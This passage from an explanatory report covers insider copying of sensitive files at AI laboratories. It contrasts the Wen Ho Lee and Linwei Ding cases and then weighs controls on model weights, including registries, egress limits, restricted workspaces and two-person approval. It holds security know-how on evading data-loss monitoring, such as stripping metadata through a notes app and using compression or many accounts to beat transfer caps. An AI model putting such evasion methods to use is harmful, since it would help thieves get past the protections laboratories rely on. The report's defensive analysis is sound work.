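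People working to a deadline often copy files late at night or just before a holiday. Copying shortly before a resignation is more suspicious, but someone who is leaving may also be writing handover notes at home. It is most useful to compare the timing of the copying with events outside the company, such as a job interview or a meeting with investors, but the employer usually doesn't know about those at the time.

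People sometimes hide copies from software for ordinary reasons, so concealment is not always a sign of theft. Kirlappos and colleagues found honest staff changing file extensions to get past a filter. Others delete a copy because they have just learned it was forbidden. It helps to ask whether the person also hid the copy from other people. An engineer who renames a file and tells her team how she did it is trying to get around the filter, whereas one who lies to her team about the file has something else to hide.

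A transfer to a personal account is the weakest sign of theft, because convenience copies usually go there. A transfer to a competitor is much stronger evidence. A transfer to an unfamiliar address may still be innocent, since the address could belong to a partner university or to a spouse whose laptop the researcher borrowed.

Someone who copies again after a warning probably knows the rule. But if the remote connection is still slow, an honest employee with the same deadline has the same reason to copy again. Backup software may also repeat the copy every night without the employee doing anything. Repeated copying is stronger evidence of theft if the employer offered a workable alternative and the employee ignored it.

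People also give false or empty justifications out of haste or fear. A menu of reasons may have no option that fits, and someone who fears being fired for an honest answer may say that a manager approved the copy. A false statement is stronger evidence of theft if the person had time to think about it, particularly if it hides other copies or another employer.

### Wen Ho Lee's backup tapes

Wen Ho Lee was a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In 1993, 1994 and 1997 he moved computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions, and input data for them, from the laboratory's secure network to an unsecured one and copied them to portable tapes.

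The FBI had been investigating him over a suspected leak of an American warhead design to China. Prosecutors never charged him with passing on the design. After the laboratory fired him in March 1999, investigators searched his computer files and found the copying. In December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts, some of which carried a possible life sentence.

Lee said the tapes were backups. He had lost work when the laboratory changed its computer systems and wanted to avoid losing more. Prosecutors suggested that he wanted the codes to improve his chances of finding a job abroad at a time when he feared losing his own. Lee could have had both motives.

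Much of the evidence looked bad for Lee. He had taken an enormous amount of material, removed classification markings from files, and deleted many of the copies once he was under suspicion. Seven tapes were missing. He said he had thrown them away, and the FBI later searched a landfill without finding them.

One of the most damaging pieces of evidence was an FBI agent's testimony that Lee had deceived a colleague by asking to use the colleague's computer to download a résumé. In August 2000 the agent admitted that this testimony was wrong. The defense also pointed out that the laboratory had not formally classified the files as secret when Lee copied them. They had a provisional marking that required less protection, and the laboratory raised the classification afterwards.

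In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defense information, and the government dropped the other 58. He had already spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, and the judge, James Parker, sentenced him to time served. Parker apologized to him for the unfair way the government had held him.

The plea established that Lee broke the law, but no court decided why he made the tapes. If his account is true, he resembles the employee who set up a forbidden nightly backup because she had once lost a week's work, though his files were far more sensitive because they described nuclear weapons. Because some tapes were missing, he could not prove his account, and investigators could not rule out a worse explanation.

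### Linwei Ding's notes

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software for its AI data centers. On May 21, 2022, he uploaded 129 files to a personal Google account, according to The Wire China, a news magazine that covered his trial. By the following spring he had uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents prosecutors called trade secrets described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of the chips into a supercomputer. The uploads did not include model weights.

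Ding copied text and screenshots into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details such as the author and original folder, which the monitoring software used to recognize sensitive files. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day, so a rule that flagged one event in 10,000 would produce 600 alerts daily.

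Ding's copying alone could have been the habit of a diligent note-taker. He had kept notes on his work and private life since he joined Google, including a summary of a self-help book. His lawyers told the jury he copied the material to retain knowledge of his own work. His attorney Grant Fondo argued that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). According to the defense, more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents, and some had no confidentiality notice.

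Most of the evidence against him concerned his other activities at the time. He spoke to the head of a Chinese start-up in May 2022, the month of the first upload, and soon accepted an offer to become its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build AI computing systems in China. Prosecutors told the jury that he uploaded more documents when potential investors wanted more technical detail. In one slide, he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

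Ding also deceived people. When he applied to a Chinese start-up program, he named a Google vice president he had never met as a reference, with an email address that prosecutors said Ding had created. The day after someone from the program emailed that address to ask for a call, he downloaded a voice changer. While he was in China in December 2023, he had an intern scan his badge at Google's office.

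Google had a chance to discover this on December 8, after it detected a smaller upload to another of his personal accounts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) states that Ding told an investigator he had wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He did not mention the more than 1,000 files he had already taken, and he signed an affidavit that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public Google information. The investigator closed the case.

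He then downloaded those files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. Google learned about his company from an outsider in late December, and only then searched his older activity and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his house the day before the flight.

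In January 2026, a jury deliberated for less than three hours before convicting Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his view that "overwhelming evidence" showed Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

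Judge Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions in August. Ding had sought business with Chinese state bodies in late 2023, but Chhabria would not infer from this what Ding had intended when he uploaded the files months earlier. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found that the later evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government".

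On September 1, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which he thought too low for the seriousness of the theft (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The defense had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling (Associated Press, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

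### How the two cases differ

| Sign | Lee | Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | A very large set of codes and data | About 14,000 pages |
| Timing | Prosecutors pointed to fears about his job | Began in the month he spoke to a start-up |
| Concealment | Removed markings; deleted files while under suspicion | Copied through a notes app; had his badge scanned; deleted files |
| Destination | Unsecured network and portable tapes | Personal cloud accounts, then his own computer |
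| After a warning | Not an issue in the case | Downloaded the files after swearing he had deleted such material |
| Explanation | Backups, which nobody disproved | A record of his own work; he also denied having another job |

An investigator with only the computer records might have found Lee at least as suspicious as Ding. The two cases differ mainly in the evidence from outside those records, such as Ding's pitches to investors, his messages to business partners and the false reference. Google had none of that evidence until an outsider contacted the company.

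Ding's own explanations did not describe convenience copying, because neither purpose he gave was a task for Google. He told Google that he wanted evidence of his work. In an FBI interview, which the jury did not hear because agents had not read him his rights, he said the notes were "only for my career". His lawyers pointed out that prosecutors had no evidence he opened the notes after uploading them. If he never opened them, that may be a reason to doubt that he used them for Zhisuan, but it also suggests he did not copy them to work on in the evening.

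Chhabria's ruling also affects how employers should interpret an old copy. If a researcher takes a checkpoint home in March to finish an experiment and offers it to a rival in October, the offer is strong evidence of the researcher's intent in October but weaker evidence of their intent in March, when they may have made the copy honestly.

### The cost of each mistake

An investigator can mistakenly accuse an honest researcher or excuse a thief, and guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. In the base-rate example, accusing everyone with both signs would catch about six thieves and miss nearly four, but it would also accuse about ten honest people. Accusing only people with three signs would reduce the number of honest people accused to one, but would miss about half the thieves.

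Lee's experience is an extreme example of the harm a mistaken suspicion can do, although he had broken the law. In 2006 the US government and five news organizations paid more than $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks about him to the press. A company that wrongly suspects an employee can end their career, and it may lose other researchers who think they would be treated the same way.

Ding was born in China and Lee in Taiwan, and critics argued that Lee's ethnicity had made him a target. The Wire China notes that a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin led rights groups to criticize the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ended in 2022. If a laboratory examines one group of staff more closely, it will find more violations in that group even if everyone copies at the same rate, and the extra findings will seem to justify the suspicion.

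Google made the opposite mistake when it accepted Ding's affidavit. The damage may have been limited, since prosecutors did not show that he had passed the documents on. But this was partly luck, because the tip that exposed him arrived about nine days before his flight. A thief who stole a checkpoint could sell copies within a few days, and nobody could recall them.

Suppose a wrongful accusation costs a laboratory A, excusing a thief costs it T, and an accusation always prevents the theft from doing harm. An accusation is worth making when the probability of theft is above A ÷ (A + T). If A is $500,000, the threshold is 91% for a set of slides whose theft would cost $50,000, and 20% for a training method whose theft would cost $2 million.

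For a checkpoint worth $500 million, the threshold for accusing someone is a 0.1% probability of theft. Since 1% of the people flagged in the example are thieves, the laboratory would have to accuse all 1,000 of them, including 990 honest ones. This absurd result comes from assuming that an accusation prevents the harm. In practice, an accusation does not retrieve a file, and the laboratory can retrieve it without accusing anyone.

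### Responses that need no verdict

A laboratory can take several steps before it decides what someone intended.

| Step | If the person is honest | If the person is a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | Can confirm their account later | Keeps evidence they may try to delete |
| Search for other copies | May find ones they had forgotten | May find ones they are hiding |
| Retrieve or delete the copy | Removes the risk that someone else gets it | Removes only the copies the laboratory knows about |
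| Record an explanation | Protects them if questions arise later | Commits them to a story that others can check |
| Pause bulk copying for a few days | Causes some delay | Makes further copying harder |
| Fix the obstacle | Removes their reason to copy | Has little effect |

A laboratory should secure its records before it contacts anyone. Google's logs recorded Ding deleting thousands of PDF files from his laptop the morning after Google suspended his access. The laboratory should then search for other copies before asking about the one it has found. Google asked Ding for an explanation and told him to delete the files, but it relied on his word. If it had searched his older uploads on December 8, it would probably have found the 1,000 files, since the records that exposed them three weeks later already existed. Such searches intrude on people's privacy, so, as in offboarding, a laboratory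 should limit them to those who handled the most sensitive files.

The explanation is most useful if the researcher gives it before seeing the evidence, and in enough detail to check. A researcher who took a checkpoint home to finish an experiment should be able to name the experiment, the deadline and the computer she used. Her team will probably know about the work, and there may be results. An experiment that nobody has heard of is a much stronger sign of theft than small mistakes about dates. A written explanation can also matter in court. The jury never heard Ding's FBI interview, but it did hear Google's investigator describe Ding's denial that he had another job.

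These steps do not replace an investigation, because a thief may cooperate with all of them, keep a hidden copy and go unpunished. The laboratory still has to judge intent if the researcher's explanation proves false on an important point or a copy has reached someone else. In other cases, it can close the file without finding the researcher innocent or guilty, and keep the record in case the same person's name comes up again.

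## Limiting and tracking checkpoint copies

A laboratory can ask for a stray checkpoint back without deciding whether the person who copied it meant harm, but it must first know the copy exists. It can keep weights in a few monitored systems, register every copy and cap how fast data can leave (an egress limit). It can also give researchers a workspace where they run and study models without downloading them.

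### Fewer places to copy from

RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights describes five security levels, from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. At level 2, a laboratory keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and monitors copies across its network. RAND considers it critical to gather all copies into a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this. An access rule on the main storage system does not protect a copy that the test team keeps on its own server.

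Storing checkpoints centrally also affects well-meaning researchers. When five teams keep separate copies of the same checkpoint, a researcher in a hurry will take it from whichever location responds first, which may be the one with the loosest permissions. If there is only one location, everyone is subject to the same access rules and leaves the same records.

Centralizing checkpoints does not stop people who can read the file from copying it. RAND acknowledges that security level 2 leaves out insider threats, although they are one of the biggest risks at that level. At level 3, a laboratory gives fewer people access and enforces its policies through software instead of trusting staff to comply.

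The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. If 5% of people with access make a private copy each year, cutting the list from 200 people to 30 would reduce the expected number of copies from 10 a year to 1.5. But the 170 people removed would still have experiments to run, and some would ask a colleague with access to send them the file.

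### A registry with owners and expiry dates

A useful registry would record each copy's location, owner, source checkpoint, purpose and expiry date. The storage software should create the entry when it makes the copy, because a researcher in a hurry won't fill in a form.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a simpler version. ASIS International reports that the code calls for a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store an unreleased model's weights. Providers must also prevent unauthorized copying to unmanaged devices, which would normally include an employee's own laptop. This rule covers convenience copying as well as theft. But a list of locations is less informative than a list of copies, since one storage system can hold hundreds of checkpoints. A laboratory that wants to know who owns each checkpoint and when it can be deleted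 must record that too.

The expiry date is probably the registry's most useful field for well-meaning staff, who tend to keep files because nobody reminds them to delete them. Suppose staff make ten approved copies a day. Without expiry dates, the laboratory would have 3,650 copies after a year if nobody deleted any. If copies expire after 30 days and owners renew one in five each time, a copy lasts 37.5 days on average, and the laboratory would hold about 375 at once. The registry also shows which copies need a new owner when an employee resigns.

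Someone who copies a checkpoint to her own laptop for convenience is unlikely to register it, so the most worrying copies will be missing from the registry. The laboratory can look for them by comparing the registry with the storage system's read logs. If someone read all 140 GB of a checkpoint on Friday and no new entry appeared in the registry, either a job loaded the model into memory or somebody made an unregistered copy. Because ordinary jobs also read the whole file, each job must record its number when it reads the file, or nearly every alert will be false.

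### What an egress limit protects

The time needed to copy a file out is its size in bits divided by the permitted transfer rate. A one-terabyte file is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 megabit per second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

| Asset | Size | Time to leave at 1 megabit per second | Share gone after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier checkpoint | 1 TB | 93 days | 8% |
| The same checkpoint, compressed to a quarter | 250 GB | 23 days | 30% |
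| Model with 70 billion weights | 140 GB | 13 days | 54% |
| The same model, compressed | 35 GB | 3 days | All |
| Adapter | 300 MB | 40 minutes | All |
| Folder of code and notes | 2 MB | 16 seconds | All |

The cap only gives the security team time to notice an unusual transfer. If detection takes time T and the cap is R, up to R × T of data can leave first. At 1 megabit per second, that is about 76 GB in a week. Protecting a file of size S therefore requires a cap below S ÷ T. With a one-week delay, that is just under half a megabit per second for the 35 GB model. For the adapter it is about 4 kilobits per second, which would make ordinary work impossible.

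If a researcher starts copying the 35 GB model to her home computer at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the transfer will finish shortly before midnight on Monday. If she needs the copy for a deadline before then, she will probably give up and ask for help. The adapter is much smaller and would finish copying that same evening.

A determined thief would first compress the frontier checkpoint, cutting the time needed to send it out from 93 days to 23. If the cap applied to each account separately, a thief with 20 accounts could send the full version in less than five days. The laboratory therefore has to cap the whole protected network, which also restricts researchers. At 1 megabit per second, 10.8 GB can leave in a day, or 108 MB for each of 100 researchers, which is plenty for charts and test scores.

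The shared allowance for sending data out of the protected network is too small for some kinds of research. A researcher might record the activity at one layer of a model while it reads 100,000 fragments of text. At 8,192 two-byte numbers per fragment, the recording would be 1.6 GB, and sending it out would use everyone's allowance for 3.6 hours. The laboratory would have to let her analyze it inside the network. Servers that answer customers need a higher limit, because 500 simultaneous conversations at 40 words a second would fill the connection.

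The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about limits of this kind. Some called them incredibly useful and said they need not significantly restrict legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and severely harmful to that work. Both views may be correct, for different assets. A limit can protect a full-size frontier checkpoint, and it can protect a medium-sized model if the security team reacts within days, but it does almost nothing for adapters, code and notes. It also covers only network transfers, so a laboratory must separately prevent copying to portable drives.

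### Running a model without downloading it

At level 3, RAND recommends that authorized users work with weights only through software that reduces the risk of copying. A researcher submits a job that names a checkpoint but has no permission to open any weight files. The software loads the weights on the cluster, runs the job and returns answers, scores or charts. If the job fine-tunes the model, the software saves the new weights in the same protected storage and gives the researcher a reference to them.

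The workspace has to offer few functions, because a function that returns any weight on request would let a user slowly download the whole model. RAND advises that code with access to weights provide only simple forms of access and use as little outside software as possible. A researcher with a new method of analysis may therefore have to wait for the workspace's engineers to add it. Many of RAND's experts also favored confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted while processing it. Confidential computing was not ready for routine use in mid-2024.

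Some tasks will still require full access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-person rule for these cases. An employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically, which prevents someone from keeping access long after a task ends but does not delete a copy they have already made.

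The rule takes up staff time. If 100 researchers each make five requests a week, and each request takes ten minutes from the researcher and five from the approver, the laboratory loses 125 hours a week, or about three full-time jobs. If a workspace handled four-fifths of those tasks without full access, the loss would fall to 25 hours. Fewer requests would also help the approvers, who are likely to approve everything unread if they see dozens a day. RAND argues that restricted interfaces like this can significantly ease the conflict between security and productivity, but its view rests on expert judgment, not on measurements of how fast researchers worked before and after.

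### Stated policies and outside checks

A company's statements about its controls are not evidence that they work. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls for its weights and had introduced "preliminary" limits on the rate of outbound data. It hoped eventually to set these limits so low that stealing weights before detection would be very difficult. Setting them had already required the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. But its report did not say what the limits were, and it listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" as work still to do.

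According to Anthropic, outside auditors reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. The company also holds certifications that required audits, including ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. Such certifications do not establish that the controls would stop a researcher from taking a checkpoint home. Anthropic also hires specialists to simulate attacks, but its report does not include their results.

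Among insiders, Anthropic's standard covers only "basic" ones, employees without access to the systems that process weights. An employee who has that access, or can request it, is a "sophisticated" insider and outside the standard's scope. Because the label depends on access rather than skill or malice, it would include an honest researcher with permission to load a checkpoint. The egress limit and the two-person rule may still stop her from making a convenience copy, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections were sufficient against people in her position, and it has said it will improve them.

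OpenAI said in 2023 that it kept unreleased weights within the company and Microsoft, but the statement does not describe what either company does to stop its own staff from making more copies.

The EU code could lead to more outside scrutiny. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signing is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's enforcement, which can include requests for information and access to models, was due to begin on August 2, 2026. A registry is internal, so the public can learn whether it is accurate only if a regulator or auditor checks it against actual storage and publishes the result.

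### Why code and notes are harder to contain

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. The paper found that this knowledge is hard to centralize because it exists in code on developers' computers, in documents and messages, and in people's heads. Researchers may keep code, notebooks and documentation on personal devices. Email attachments, chat logs, abandoned code and drafts of conference talks can reveal the same techniques.

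Staff who copy for convenience are more likely to take these files home than to take a frontier checkpoint. A training script opens on any laptop, while a 1 TB checkpoint needs expensive hardware. More people work with code and results every day, and they can copy a useful part in seconds without thinking of it as taking anything. In Verizon's logs, source code was the most common type of data that employees sent to unauthorized AI services, which fits this pattern. This is still an inference, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about possible leaks and did not count how often staff copy anything.

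Losing these files can also be serious. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they provide only one model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has enough computing power and skilled staff. Algorithmic progress halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, a rival that obtained eight months of such progress could train an equally good model with half the computation.

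The main proposed remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing sensitive knowledge so that few people or devices hold all of it. At level 2, this is only a habit of sharing research with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, bans personal devices and portable drives for AI research, and limits clipboard copying. At level 4, staff may work remotely only from approved fixed locations and may not use cloud-based AI coding assistants. Level 5 forbids remote work on the most sensitive techniques, and staff might have to live on site.

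Compartment rules slow down far more of a researcher's day than a limit on opening checkpoints does, and they make it harder to combine ideas from different areas, which is often how researchers make progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the experts mostly agreed that strong protection was necessary and costly, but disagreed about whether it was worth the cost for a particular organization.

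### Does removing the need to copy work better than forbidding it?

There are good reasons to think better official tools would reduce copying by honest staff. The employees Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed kept local copies because the official connection was slow, and Netskope saw less use of personal AI accounts as managed accounts spread. But neither source compares the effect of better tools with that of stricter rules.

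The published figures on the FDIC's ban on routine copying to removable media also do not show how many people found another way to take their work home. They cover only the number of accounts that could still use memory sticks.

A laboratory can block checkpoint downloads and also give researchers a workspace for using the files. The block works on honest researchers and thieves alike, and the workspace gives the honest ones less reason to look for a way around it. Staff can photograph or retype code and notes, so a ban on copying those depends much more on cooperation. Making the approved tools for code and notes faster is therefore likely to prevent more copies than another warning would.

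A workspace removes the need to copy only if researchers can use it when they need to. The researcher who wanted a checkpoint on Friday wanted it because the cluster was full, and a workspace on the same cluster would not have helped her. A laboratory with 1,000 processors could reserve 20 for short, urgent jobs. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, this would cost about $350,000 a year even if the processors were always idle. That is little compared with the value of a frontier model, but the laboratory would lose 2% of its capacity for other experiments.

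A laboratory could test the claim by giving the workspace to half its teams a few months before the rest. It could then compare how often each group asked for full access, tried a blocked transfer or read a whole checkpoint without registering a copy. It should also compare how long experiments took, because copying might fall only because research had slowed.

### Approved copies that expire

Some work will still need a copy outside central storage, for example when a researcher tests a small model on a device without a reliable connection. The laboratory can approve a copy with an end date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include such copies at level 4, for data that contains sensitive techniques. These copies become inaccessible after a time limit, at the end of a project or when they lose contact with the network, without relying on anyone to delete them.

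In one possible design, the laboratory encrypts the file and puts it on a company laptop. The laptop fetches the key from a server each morning, keeps it only in memory and erases it overnight. When the approval expires on Monday, the server stops sending the key and the file becomes unreadable. A thief who takes the laptop while it is switched off gets only the encrypted file.

This arrangement does not stop a dishonest researcher, or malicious software on the laptop, from saving the unencrypted data while the file is open. The expiry date mainly protects against forgotten copies. If a copy on a laptop has the 2% yearly chance of compromise assumed earlier, the chance over a three-day weekend is about 0.016%, so roughly 120 weekend copies carry the same risk as one kept for a year. Even if easy approval made copying ten times as common, the total risk would be lower than if people kept their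 copies indefinitely.

Approval has to be quick for this to work. If it takes two days, a researcher with a Monday deadline will make her own copy, without encryption or an expiry date. The laboratory could approve requests for ordinary code and notes automatically and have a manager on call to approve copies of small models. It should add each approved copy to the registry, so that an investigator who finds the file can see that the researcher had permission.

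Frontier model weights should stay off laptops altogether. If a researcher needs a separate copy so that colleagues cannot change or delete it during an experiment, the laboratory can put one on another server in the protected network and give it the same expiry date.
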